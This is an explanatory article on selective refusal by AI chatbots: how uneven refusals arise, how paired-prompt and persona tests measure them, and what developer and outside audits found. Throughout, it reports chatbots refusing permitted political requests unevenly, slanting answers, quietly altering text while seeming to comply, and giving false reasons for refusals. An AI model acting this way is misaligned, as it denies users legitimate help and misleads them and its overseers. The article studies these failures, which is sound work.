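# Selective refusal by AI chatbots as an unintended political influence on whole populations

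## What selective refusal is and how it could affect politics

AI chatbots sometimes decline user requests, including political ones. Selective refusal means refusing comparable requests at different rates depending on the political side, the user or the subject. In a video that spread on the social platform X in September 2024, two months before the US presidential election, a woman asked Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, why she should vote for Donald Trump. Alexa replied that it could not promote a specific party or candidate. When she asked the same question about Kamala Harris, Alexa gave a string of reasons, according to The Washington Post's *Amazon's Alexa favored Harris over Trump after AI upgrade* (2024).

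This seems to have happened because Amazon staff had written manual overrides that blocked such questions about Trump and Joe Biden. They had written none for Harris because hardly anyone was asking about her. Between July 21, when she entered the race, and September 2, users asked Alexa for reasons to vote for Trump 14,000 times and for Harris 225 times. These details come from Fox Business' *Amazon Alexa's pro-Harris responses weren't pre-programmed*, which relied on one unnamed source familiar with Amazon's briefing to congressional staff. The Washington Post, working from internal documents, linked the incident to language-model software that Amazon had added the year before to make Alexa more accurate. If both accounts are right, nobody at Amazon decided to favour Harris.

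### Refusals, hedged answers and slanted answers

A chatbot refuses when it declines to do all or part of what the user asked. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (Yadav, Ortu and colleagues, 2025) separates complete refusals, which give the user nothing, from partial ones, which mix reluctance with some help. A hedged answer responds to the request without providing what was asked for, for example by giving both sides when the user wanted one. A slanted answer does what the user asked but favours one political side in its content or emphasis.

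Suppose a user asks for a short post arguing against a carbon tax. If the chatbot says it cannot help with political persuasion, it has refused completely. If it offers two bare talking points but declines to write the post, the refusal is partial. If it gives a neutral overview of the pros and cons instead, the answer is hedged. If it writes a weak post but would write a much stronger one in favour of the tax, the answer is slanted.

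These categories overlap. A post that ends with one sentence of counterargument is still an answer, but a post with three paragraphs of counterargument is hard to tell from a hedge. Researchers also define refusal differently. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank based at Vanderbilt University, counted a response that contradicted the user's request as a refusal, but not one that engaged with the request and added counterarguments. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) also counts a response that takes no position as a refusal. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), Dai, Lurie and colleagues asked models to repeat Wikipedia articles and found that some responses quietly replaced or cut parts of the text while appearing to comply. They analysed these responses separately and left them out of their refusal rates.

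The definition of refusal can affect the measured rate more than anything else. In one set of figures, from *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 1% of requests but volunteered caveats or opposing views in 37%. It therefore seems best to count refusals and hedged answers separately, especially since a hedged answer gives the user at least some of the information. Slant also needs its own measure, and Yadav and colleagues exclude omission and selective framing from their study because such responses contain no refusal to count.

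### Where refusals arise

A large language model, the system underneath a chatbot, first learns to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. At this stage it has little tendency to answer questions, let alone refuse them. Timoneda notes that such a model, when asked for the capital of France, may well continue with another question about Germany. But it does learn which words tend to appear together. If one side's usual terms appear in the collection mostly on hostile or conspiratorial pages, the model will probably associate those terms with hostility and conspiracy, and later training builds on these associations.

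Developers add most refusal behaviour after a model's initial training, by showing it harmful requests paired with refusals, from which it generalises. But harmful requests also contain harmless words, which Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) call "refusal triggers" in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They took harmful training requests and removed only the harm, so that a request for instructions on breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening a cabinet legally. Their test model refused about 4% of these cleaned-up requests before refusal training, and all of them after training on refusals alone. When the researchers mixed in ordinary helpful examples, weighted 0.8 against 0.2 for the refusals, the model still refused 71%. The rate fell to 45% for looser paraphrases, which shared less of the original wording.

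*Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation for why refusal spreads to other prompts. Training a model to give a certain response to one prompt also makes it more likely to give that response to other prompts, roughly in proportion to how similarly it processes them internally. Training a model to refuse some toxic prompts therefore makes it more likely to refuse other toxic prompts, as well as harmless prompts that it processes in a similar way.

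This could become political. Hate speech against immigrants and many lawful arguments for lower immigration are likely to contain the same words, such as "invasion" and "deport". A request for a speech in favour of stricter deportation rules would then resemble the refused examples more closely than a request for a speech in favour of more visas. This would open a refusal gap (the difference between the two refusal rates, in percentage points) even if no one had written a rule about immigration policy. Misinformation examples could likewise lead a model to refuse a request for an essay on errors in vote counting. The effect could also work against the left, since a call to abolish the police or to resist an occupation may look much like incitement. Xue and colleagues did not test political requests, so this step is an inference. Some evidence suggests that models react to surface wording.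 In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English and none in Swahili.

Human raters then rank several answers to the same prompt, a second system called a reward model learns to predict their rankings, and developers tune the chatbot to score well with it. A rater who finds one side's case distasteful may rank a polite refusal above a competent statement of that case. Reward models can also develop a political bias that no rater intended. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) describes reward models trained only to prefer true statements, on data from which the researchers had removed explicitly political content. In 11 of 12 cases, these models still scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones. Those scores were for statements, not refusals, but if one side's arguments score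 lower, refusing to make them scores relatively better.

Raters also work from written rules, and the public versions are often vague. When The Future of Free Speech reviewed eight developers in 2025, seven had rules on hate speech, but only the French company Mistral AI said precisely which groups its rule protected. A ban on "hateful" content leaves whoever applies it to decide what counts as hateful. Similarly, a system prompt, the set of instructions a developer places before every conversation, may tell the model to stay out of contested political questions, but the model still has to decide which questions are contested. If it treats one side's position as plain fact or common decency, it will help that side and decline to help the other.

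Many products also run a separate filter over the user's request or the model's answer. This filter can block political content even if it wasn't designed to detect politics. Dai and colleagues found that OpenAI's moderation filter flagged biographical text about Joe Biden's family as violent because it described the car crash that killed his first wife and daughter. Such filters would tend to block more text about candidates whose lives or platforms involve war or crime.

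The last type is the product-level block, a rule in the consumer app that stops a query regardless of how the underlying model would have answered. Alexa's overrides were blocks of this kind, and they show how a list of names goes out of date during a campaign. A blanket ban on election questions, which Google and Microsoft had imposed on their chatbots by 2024, avoids that mistake, but someone still has to decide what counts as an election question. Researchers can easily miss these blocks because they usually query models through an API, a programming interface that bypasses the consumer app.

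### Why intent is hard to establish

After seeing Alexa's two responses, Senator Lindsey Graham wrote to Amazon's chief executive that they suggested the company's technology was interfering in the election in favour of one candidate. An incomplete list of overrides could explain the responses equally well, and only Amazon's internal records could show which explanation was correct.

Developers disclose only part of how they build their systems, so outsiders usually cannot tell which stage of development produced a given behaviour, as Timoneda points out. The Future of Free Speech similarly concludes that, without more openness about training, outsiders cannot tell whether a restriction reflects a real safety concern, a business interest or an accidental bias.

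Asking the chatbot why it refused does not help much. Many refusals give no reason; of 144 bare refusals by GPT-4o in *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 72% were identical. When a model does give a reason, it may be wrong. GPT-4.1 cited length as one reason for declining to repeat an article on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, yet Dai and colleagues counted more than 380 cases in which it had repeated longer articles. The Oversight Board's *An Export We Don't Want* warns that such explanations sound confident but do not explain how the models respond, and can be highly misleading.

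Better tests can rule out some explanations for political refusals. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) compares refusals of political requests with refusals of non-political requests of similar severity, so that a model that is cautious about everything is not mistaken for one that censors politics. If a gap remains, politics has something to do with it, but the cause could still be vocabulary, raters or an order from management. The gap may not even reflect a preference for one side. *Poli-Bias* (2026) tested several models on mirrored versions of international conflicts and suggests that some of the differences it found come from how models handle hypothetical scenarios. It adds that users still receive different analyses depending on which version they ask about.

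The meaning of "unintended" is also disputed. *LLM Civic Discourse*, a short primer on the field, argues that the political outputs of language models are not accidental, because they follow from developers' decisions about data, training and deployment. Somebody did choose to write Alexa's overrides, but that doesn't mean anybody chose the gap. It is probably more useful to distinguish between intending a rule and intending its uneven result, though outputs alone can't show whether developers intended either.

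### By side, by user and by subject

Chatbots can refuse to argue one side of an issue more often than the other, and the sides need not be political parties. The Alexa case is one example. In another, a test reported in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *AI chatbots refuse to produce 'controversial' output* (2024), every chatbot refused to write posts opposing transgender women's participation in women's sports tournaments, while most wrote posts supporting it. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) found in *Clash of Languages* that requests to argue against a position were refused more often than requests to argue for it, across topics that included environmental policies and national identity.

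Unevenness by user occurs when a chatbot answers a question for some people but refuses the same question from others. A chatbot can learn a user's politics from an earlier remark or guess them from something unrelated. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) found signs that an older model inferred political identity from the sports team a user supported. This form is particularly hard for those affected to notice because each person sees only their own conversation.

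Refusal is uneven by subject when a chatbot declines requests about some countries, groups, leaders or issues more often than others. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) used the term "selective refusal" in this sense, for toxic requests aimed at different demographic groups. A chatbot that declines every request about immigration, for or against, may hurt the party campaigning on immigration more than the party that would rather talk about health care, even though it treats both sides of the immigration debate the same.

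### From a refusal to a political effect

For refusals to shift opinion in a whole population, four conditions must hold. Enough people must ask a chatbot an affected question; their share of the population is the reach. The chatbot must refuse one side's requests more often than the other's, and this difference is the refusal gap. Some of the refused users must fail to find equivalent information elsewhere; they make up the unreplaced share. Finally, not receiving the answer must change people's political attitudes, and the average change this causes in a person's attitude is the effect per missed answer.

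The total effect is the product of these links, so one weak link is enough to make it small. While the Harris override was missing, the refusal gap on Alexa was presumably almost complete. But the 14,000 requests about Trump came from at most 14,000 people, in an election with more than 150 million voters, and any of those people could have found the case for Trump elsewhere in seconds. Alexa's refusals can therefore have changed very few votes. A general-purpose chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could reach far more people, although its refusal gap will usually be much smaller. No known study measures the whole chain. Audits measure the refusal gap directly, but estimates of the other links rely on surveys and on experiments with search engines and persuasive messages.

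Even the direction of the effect is uncertain, because it depends on who is asking. If undecided voters ask for the case for a candidate and the chatbot refuses, that candidate probably loses a little support. Committed supporters are unlikely to change their minds because of a refusal, but they may have wanted a post or a leaflet to persuade other people, who then never see it. This could matter quite a lot, because most of the models tested by The Future of Free Speech were more likely to set out arguments in the abstract than to write a Facebook post. Opponents who ask for the candidate's best case and are refused miss a chance to be persuaded by it, or perhaps to prepare a rebuttal.

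People may also react to the refusal itself. A user who concludes that the chatbot is biased may trust it less, or become more sympathetic to the side it seems to be silencing. The Alexa video drew millions of views, so many more people heard about the refusal than encountered it themselves. Trump's spokesman soon cited it as evidence of election interference by big technology companies.

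## Testing whether a chatbot refuses one political side more often

The refusal gap is the easiest of the four links to measure, because anyone who can query a chatbot can test for it. The usual method is paired prompts: two requests on the same topic, identical in task and opposite in political direction. The tester sends both, notes whether the chatbot refuses either one, and does this for many topics. (Persona tests, which keep the question fixed and change what the chatbot knows about the user, measure something else.)

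Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published a large test of this kind in November 2025. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes how the company ran 1,350 pairs of prompts on six models from five developers. Anthropic also released the prompts and grading instructions, so others can inspect its choices and repeat the test.

### Choosing topics and tasks

The tester first needs a list of political topics. Anthropic used 150, mostly from current US debates. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with 100 topics, drawn from the main US party platforms and from cultural issues such as gender roles and parenting.

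The tester then has to decide how much weight to give each topic. Anthropic weighted all pairs equally, though it noted that an ideal test might give more weight to topics the public cares about. This choice can change the result a lot. Suppose a chatbot refuses right-leaning requests about immigration 10 percentage points more often than left-leaning ones, and treats the two sides equally on the other 149 topics. With equal weights, the overall gap is only 0.07 points. But if immigration makes up a fifth of the political requests people send, the gap they encounter is 2 points. Equal weights are fine for checking whether a model has a general lean, but weighting topics by real usage is better for estimating an effect on the public. Usually only the developer has the usage data.

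An average across topics can also hide opposite gaps. A chatbot might refuse right-wing requests more often on immigration and left-wing requests more often on policing, so it helps to publish results by topic as well.

Anthropic used nine types of task, with one pair of prompts for each combination of topic and task. Some prompts asked for a persuasive essay or a funny story, others for an evaluation of the evidence or the model's opinion. A test made up only of factual questions would probably miss much of the unequal treatment, because models seem to treat the two sides least equally when they have to argue for one of them. Anthropic discusses this in its system cards, the reports it publishes on the testing of each new model. In the card for Claude Opus 5, it reports that the older Opus 4.8 was more likely to write a fuller persuasive essay for one side, or to attach disclaimers to only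 one.

### Writing the pairs

The two prompts in a pair should differ only in political direction. For example, one could ask for an essay arguing that the US should admit more immigrants, and the other for an essay arguing that it should admit fewer. If only one of the prompts also contained an insult or a conspiracy theory, the tester couldn't tell whether the chatbot was reacting to that or to the politics.

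It is hard to write liberal and conservative versions of a question that differ only in their politics. OpenAI wrote five versions of each question, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. On immigration, the mildly liberal version asks why conservatives oppose immigrants coming from the southern border, while the mildly conservative one asks for the biggest costs of an open border. The first is about other people's motives and the second is about policy, so a model could answer them differently for reasons unrelated to politics. OpenAI wanted to see how its models handle a realistic range of users, and the questions suit that purpose better than they suit measuring whether a model refuses one side more often.

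Amayuelas and colleagues found that chatbots refuse to argue against a position more often than they refuse to argue for one, so the wording of prompts can also skew the results. If the tester always asks for left-leaning arguments for a policy, such as gun control, and right-leaning arguments against it, this difference will look like a bias against the right. The tester can avoid this by reversing the wording for half of the topics, for example by asking for a right-leaning argument for gun rights and a left-leaning argument against them.

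On some topics, requests from the two sides are not fairly comparable. For example, a request to argue that climate change is a hoax conflicts with the scientific evidence, unlike the opposite request. A chatbot that refuses only the first may be following a rule about accuracy that it would apply to either side. The gap in refusals is still real, because users who sent the first request get nothing, but it has a different explanation and perhaps a better justification. It seems sensible to group such topics separately and report the gap with and without them.

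### Sending the prompts

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get an answer one time and a refusal the next. Anthropic warns that its results may vary somewhat more between runs than its confidence intervals indicate. Testers should therefore send each prompt several times, always in a new conversation so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.

Repeating a prompt does not increase the sample size the way adding a new prompt does. If a prompt contains a word that triggers refusals, the chatbot will probably refuse it in most of ten attempts, and those refusals are one finding. The safest approach is to calculate a refusal rate for each prompt, take the difference within each pair, and treat the pair as the unit of analysis.

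The tester also has to choose between the API and the consumer app. Testing through the API is quicker and shows how the underlying model behaves, which matters for the many other products built on it. But only the app shows what most of the public gets, because its answers also depend on its system prompt, its filters and any product-level blocks like Alexa's. In the November 2025 test, Anthropic ran its own models, xAI's Grok 4 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick with their system prompts, but ran OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without any. It acknowledged that system prompts can make an appreciable difference, so some of the differences between models may come from how they were set up. Anthropic now reports separate results for the model alone and for claude.ai, its consumer service, with the public system prompt.

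### Classifying the responses

With 1,350 pairs, each model produces 2,700 responses, and each response has to be classified as a refusal or not. Both companies used a language model with written instructions to do this. Anthropic's grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, counted a response as a refusal if the model declined to help with the prompt or answer it. OpenAI's grader, GPT-5 thinking (a version of GPT-5 that reasons before it answers), used a narrower definition. It penalised a refusal only if there was no valid justification for it under the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. A refusal that follows the rules therefore doesn't count, even if the rules are stricter toward one side. To measure a refusal gap, it is better to count every refusal first and then consider whether each was justified.

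Another reason to count hedged answers separately is that graders can disagree about them. Anthropic had GPT-5 regrade a sample of 250 prompts that Claude had graded, and the two models disagreed most about how evenly Llama 4 had treated the two sides. The appendix to its *Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of responses in which one sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked, for example by only saying that the issue was complex. Claude gave such pairs a failing grade.

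The tester should then check the grader against at least two people, who should label a random sample of responses without seeing the grader's labels. The sample should include plenty of responses that the grader marked as refusals. Simple agreement is a poor measure when refusals are rare. If a model refuses 3% of prompts, a grader that never detects a refusal will still label 97% of responses correctly. It is more useful to measure what share of the real refusals the grader caught and what share of its reported refusals were real.

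Anthropic's figures only partly answer these questions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of its judgements and with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94%, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. But these figures are for even-handedness, a broader judgement about whether the two responses are equally helpful, and graders that agree can still be wrong. Anthropic also compared the overall refusal rates that different graders gave each model. The correlation was 0.91 between the two Claude graders and 0.82 between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The graders ranked the models in a similar order, but one of them could still have counted twice as many refusals as another.

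Grading errors distort the refusal gap most when they affect the two sides differently. Suppose a chatbot refuses 40 prompts from each side, but the grader catches all 40 refusals on the right and only 32 on the left. The tester will report a gap that doesn't exist. The human check should therefore cover each side separately.

### Calculating the gap

Suppose a chatbot refuses 50 of the 1,350 right-leaning prompts and 31 of the 1,350 left-leaning ones. The refusal rates are 3.7% and 2.3%, so the refusal gap is 1.4 percentage points. Overall, the chatbot refuses 81 of 2,700 prompts, or 3.0%.

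Developers usually publish only this pooled figure, which does not reveal the gap between the two sides. The same 3.0% could come from 41 refusals on one side and 40 on the other, or from 81 on one side and none on the other, a gap of 6 points. When both sides have the same number of prompts, the pooled rate is the average of the two sides' rates, so the gap can be at most twice the pooled rate, which happens when one side has no refusals.

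The tester also needs to know whether a gap of 1.4 points could be due to chance. McNemar's test, the standard tool for paired data, counts only the pairs in which the chatbot refused one prompt and answered the other. If the chatbot has no preference, these refusals should split about evenly between the two sides. The test statistic is the squared difference between the two sides' counts, divided by their sum. If the chatbot never refused both prompts in a pair, this is (50 − 31)² ÷ (50 + 31), or about 4.5. An unbiased chatbot would produce a split at least this uneven about 3% of the time (p is about 0.03).

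The p-value is only slightly below the usual 0.05 threshold. A common correction for small counts lowers the test statistic to 4.0 and raises p to just under 0.05. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from roughly 0.1 to 2.7 percentage points, so the true gap could be trivial or nearly twice the measured one.

The test result also depends on how often the chatbot refused both prompts in a pair. If it did so in 20 pairs, that leaves 30 pairs in which it refused only the right-leaning prompt and 11 in which it refused only the left-leaning one. The gap is still 1.4 points, but the statistic rises to 8.8 and p falls to about 0.003. The tester should therefore publish the number of pairs with one refusal and the number with two, as well as the refusal rate for each side.

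Small tests can't detect much when refusals are rare. Even if the chatbot refuses only one side of a pair and it is always the same side, it takes six such pairs to get below the 5% significance threshold. At a refusal rate of 3%, a test with 100 pairs would produce only about six refusals. Anthropic's test has only nine pairs per topic, which also limits what it can show about any single topic.

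### Anthropic's results

In November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 3% of the prompts, Claude Opus 4.1 refused 5%, and Llama 4 refused 9%, the highest rate of the models tested. Grok 4 refused almost none. These rates combine prompts from both political sides, so the difference in refusal rates between the sides could have been anything from zero to 18 points for Llama 4, but must have been close to zero for Grok 4.

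Anthropic has since repeated the test on its newer models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from February, gives a refusal rate of 4.5%. In April, its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company did not make generally available, reported 13.5%. By September the rate was 2.1% for Claude Mythos 5.1 through the API, according to that model's *System Card* (2026).

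| Model | Reported by | Refusal rate | Largest possible gap | Even-handedness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Anthropic, November 2025 | near 0% | near 0 points | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic, November 2025 | 3% | 6 points | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic, November 2025 | 5% | 10 points | 95% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Anthropic, November 2025 | 9% | 18 points | 66% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic, February 2026 | 4.5% | 9 points | 98.2% |
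| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic, April 2026 | 9.0% | 18 points | 96.0% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic, April 2026 | 13.5% | 27 points | 94.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5 (API) | Anthropic, September 2026 | 5.1% | 10.2 points | 94.9% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (API) | Anthropic, September 2026 | 2.1% | 4.2 points | 98.3% |

Small differences between these refusal rates probably mean little. Anthropic's figure for Sonnet 4.5 fell from 3% in November to 2.2% in February, and its figure for Opus 4.6 fell from 4.5% in February to 4.0% in April. Anthropic attributes such shifts to updates to the evaluation. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, which refused 4.7%, it says that a change in how it grades unusually formatted responses slightly altered earlier models' scores. Shifts of half a point or more make it harder to measure a gap that may be only a point or two.

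For Mythos Preview, Anthropic states that refusal rates were similar across ideological perspectives, which suggests that the increase in refusals was not one-sided. But it gives no separate figures for each perspective, so "similar" could mean a gap of one percentage point or three.

The even-handedness score might limit how large the gap could be. It reflects how many pairs received similarly helpful responses, so a pair in which the model answered one prompt and refused the other should fail. If the grader always failed such pairs, the gap for Opus 4.6 could not exceed 1.8 points, because only 1.8% of its pairs failed. But a refusal rate of 4.5% means about 120 refusals, and the failed pairs, about 24 in all, can contain at most 48 of them. The grader must therefore have passed pairs containing about 70 or more refusals. The 1.8-point limit still holds if the model refused both prompts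 in those pairs, but not if the grader passed some one-sided refusals. The results for individual pairs would show which happened.

Anthropic also runs an election test with 300 harmful requests and 300 legitimate ones, such as requests for campaign content. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports that Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately to 99.8% of these, even though the same model refused 9.0% of the paired prompts. Refusal rates therefore depend heavily on the prompts. The legitimate requests in the election test are evidently easier to accept, and they aren't matched by political side, so the near-perfect score is little evidence about the refusal gap.

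### OpenAI's and Meta's results

OpenAI's test, published in October 2025, used about 500 prompts, five on each of 100 topics. The grader scored every response from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying the user's political stance, presenting political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more fully than the other, and refusing without a valid reason. OpenAI found that refusals were rare and that bias more often appeared as personal opinions, uneven coverage or amplification. Overall scores were low. The worst model, o3, scored 0.138, and the GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. Strongly charged liberal prompts reduced the models' objectivity more than strongly charged conservative ones did.

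OpenAI's best-known figure comes from a separate analysis, in which it applied the same grading method to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic. It estimated that less than 0.01% of all responses showed signs of political bias. The total includes responses such as recipes, code and homework help, most of which could hardly be politically biased. OpenAI says that the low figure partly reflects how rare politically slanted queries are.

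The rate among political responses is the 0.01% figure divided by the political share of all responses, which OpenAI's post does not give. If 1% of responses were political, up to 1% of those could be biased, and the limit would rise to 10% if only 0.1% were political. ChatGPT also answers so many questions that even 0.01% can be a large number of responses, such as 100,000 out of a billion. The figure can't be used to measure a refusal gap between political sides, because it combines all five kinds of bias and real users don't send mirrored pairs of requests.

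When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it said that refusals on debated political and social topics were below 2%, down from 7% for Llama 3.3, and that "unequal" refusals were below 1% on a set of debated questions. The second claim is more useful. If it means that Llama 4 refused only one of the two prompts in fewer than 1% of pairs, the gap between its refusal rates for the two sides must also be below one percentage point. That is a much tighter limit than any pooled rate in the table provides, except Grok 4's.

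But Meta's announcement did not describe the prompts, their number or the grading, and Anthropic's results for Llama 4 were far worse, with 9% refusals and 66% for even-handedness. Both companies could be right, because Llama 4 may readily answer questions about debated topics but refuse to write a persuasive essay or a partisan joke. The companies may also have used different criteria to separate refusals from hedged answers. Someone could test these explanations by running Anthropic's prompts on Llama 4 one task at a time, since both the prompts and the model are available to download.

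### Models that refuse little and still slant their answers

A chatbot that rarely refuses requests can still favor one political side. GPT-5.5 refused just 1% of requests in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. The Washington Post asked GPT-5.5 and five other models political questions, then sorted the answers by whether they contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both (covered in Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?*, June 24, 2026). GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one answer, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*.

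Among the other models, the share of answers with only left-leaning arguments was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which presented both sides in the remaining 93%. Even Arya, a chatbot that the right-wing platform Gab built on "conservative principles", gave left-leaning answers 50% of the time.

In Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8 scored within about a percentage point of Sonnet 4.6 for even-handedness. That may look odd next to the Post's result, but the two tests measure different things. Anthropic's prompts mostly specify which side to take, and its tests check whether the model does the task equally well for both sides. The Post's questions let the model choose a side. A chatbot can be willing to argue either side on request and still lean one way when the user doesn't specify one.

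The Post's percentages probably overstate the slant in ordinary use. The Post limited answers to 30 words, according to AInauten's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, and queried the models through their APIs. Thirty words leave little room for a second point of view, although Gemini nearly always included one. The Decoder objects that sorting answers into left and right may be too simple, because on some topics the right-leaning position conflicts with scientific consensus or human rights.

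In another outside test, Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to four chatbots. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026) reports that the biased answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini leaned left, while Grok's mostly leaned right. But in the Post's test, Grok leaned left more often than right. So the direction of a measured slant can depend on the questions, at least for Grok.

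If a developer trained a model to refuse less, anyone tracking refusals over time would see the gap in refusals between the two political sides shrink, whether the new answers were balanced, hedged or slanted. But users on both sides would get what they asked for only if the answers were balanced.

### Developers grading themselves

Most of the refusal figures above come from companies that tested their own products. They chose the topics, wrote the prompts, defined refusal and decided which numbers to publish, and they have commercial reasons to want a good result. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* notes that a US executive order requires companies that do business with the government to keep their chatbots free of political bias. In Anthropic's test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded its own responses and those of Claude Opus 4.1 and competitors' models, and both Claude models ran with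 a system prompt instructing them to be even-handed.

Anthropic has some good replies to the suspicion that its test favours its own models. GPT-5 and a second Claude model produced broadly similar results when they did the grading. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 both scored slightly higher than Claude for even-handedness, and Anthropic later published an unflattering 13.5% for one of its own models. Most importantly, the prompts and grading instructions are public, so a sceptic can rerun the test with a different grader. OpenAI's post contains only sample prompts and a simplified version of the grader's instructions, so readers can check less of its work.

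Still, two graders that agree may both miss the same problems, especially if their developers trained them on similar text. Once the prompts are public, a developer can also train on them, deliberately or by accident, and score well without treating new topics any more equally. To avoid this, outsiders could write new prompts and keep them private until after the test. Anthropic says it is working with The Future of Free Speech and two other organisations on a broader review of how its models handle free expression, including political conversations. This could help, depending on how much freedom the reviewers have to design their own tests.

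For refusals, self-grading is probably a smaller problem than the missing breakdown by side. Judging whether a response is a refusal is much easier than judging whether two essays are equally persuasive, so a biased grader has less room to distort the result. A company that has already labelled all 2,700 responses could publish the refusal rate for each side and the number of one-sided pairs with almost no extra work, whether or not the law requires it. In the meantime, anyone willing to pay for a few thousand API queries can run Anthropic's prompts and count the refusals on each side.

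## Testing whether refusals depend on who is asking

A chatbot can refuse left-wing and right-wing requests equally often and still treat its users unequally. Suppose it refuses 10% of requests for right-wing arguments, mostly when liberals ask, and 10% of requests for left-wing arguments, mostly when conservatives ask. Each group would have trouble getting the other side's arguments from the chatbot, but a tester who sends paired prompts without saying who is asking could easily miss this pattern.

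A chatbot that refuses one side's requests no matter who makes them might shift average opinion toward the other side. One that refuses to give people their opponents' arguments would probably affect public opinion differently. It could leave the average where it was and still push the two groups apart, because each group would see fewer reasons to change its mind.

A persona test can detect whether a chatbot's refusals depend on who is asking, for example by starting one copy of a prompt with "I am liberal" and another with "I am conservative". Ideally the tester also varies the requests and compares four refusal rates: liberals and conservatives asking for left-wing material, and both groups asking for right-wing material. If only the user's stated politics vary, the test can show that a chatbot refuses conservatives more often, but not which side's arguments they miss as a result.

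### Refusing people the other side's arguments

*ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* reports all four rates for GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT when the researchers tested it in June 2024. They had the model write short self-introductions for five liberal and five conservative users, then added each introduction to the start of political requests on 15 divisive issues, including abortion, policing and gun laws.

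| | Conservative personas | Liberal personas |
|---|---|---|
| Right-wing requests refused | 44% | 76% |
| Left-wing requests refused | 68% | 40% |

GPT-3.5 refused the same right-wing requests 32 percentage points more often when the user was liberal than when the user was conservative. It refused left-wing requests 28 points more often when the user was conservative. These differences nearly cancel out if both kinds of request count equally, with refusal rates of 56% for conservative personas and 58% for liberal ones. A tester who ignored the personas would have found a gap of only 6 points between the refusal rates for right-wing and left-wing requests.

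The differences were even larger for some individual requests. GPT-3.5 refused liberal personas 37 times out of 50 when they asked for a policy to arm all teachers, but never refused conservative personas. When asked for a proposal to make climate science and activism compulsory in schools, it refused conservative personas 49 times out of 50 and liberal personas 9 times. The user's politics made no significant overall difference to how often it refused non-political requests for restricted information, so it doesn't seem to have been more likely to refuse one group in general.

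GPT-3.5's refusals also varied with details that only hinted at someone's politics. They followed the pattern for declared conservatives more closely for older, male and White personas than for younger, female and Black ones. For American football fans, the refusal pattern correlated moderately (0.42) with the politics of their team's fanbase. Inferred politics can't explain all the differences, though, because the model refused fans of the Los Angeles Chargers more often than fans of the Philadelphia Eagles on both left-wing and right-wing requests.

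These figures almost certainly overstate how much a user's politics affected ordinary requests. The researchers asked for radical policies and kept only the requests that GPT-3.5 refused for some trial personas but not for others, which removed the requests where the persona made no difference. They also counted a change of subject as a refusal. The study is good evidence that refusals can depend on the user's politics, but GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and the effect may be much larger or smaller in current models.

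### Refusals by stated ideology and race

*Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested several newer models with a dataset called POLI-SHIFT. In one part of the study, each prompt began with a short biography giving the user's ideology, race, gender, age and education, followed by a multiple-choice question from a national election survey, such as whether the US should give military assistance to Israel. The researchers wrote 2,700 biographies and combined them with up to 116 questions, which produced roughly 300,000 responses for most models.

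Five models refused at least 1% of these prompts on the first attempt:

| Model | All personas | Liberal | Neutral | Conservative | Most refused racial group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.7% | 21.2% | 33.3% | 34.6% | Indigenous (43%) |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 17.9% | 16.2% | 11.9% | 25.5% | White (22.0%) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 7.8% | 3.1% | 7.0% | 13.5% | White (11.9%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 5.4% | No trait made a difference of more than 5 points | | | |
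| GPT-6 Luna | 2.4% | No trait made a difference of more than 5 points | | | |

The first three models all refused conservatives more often than liberals, by 9 to 13 percentage points, and the two Llama models did so on every topic. But the refusal rates for neutral personas suggest that this gap arose differently across the models. Llama 3.1 8B refused neutral users almost as often as conservatives, so calling the user liberal seems to have made it less likely to refuse. Claude Haiku 5.5 refused neutral users least. Stating either ideology made it more likely to refuse, and "conservative" raised its refusal rate about three times as much as "liberal" did.

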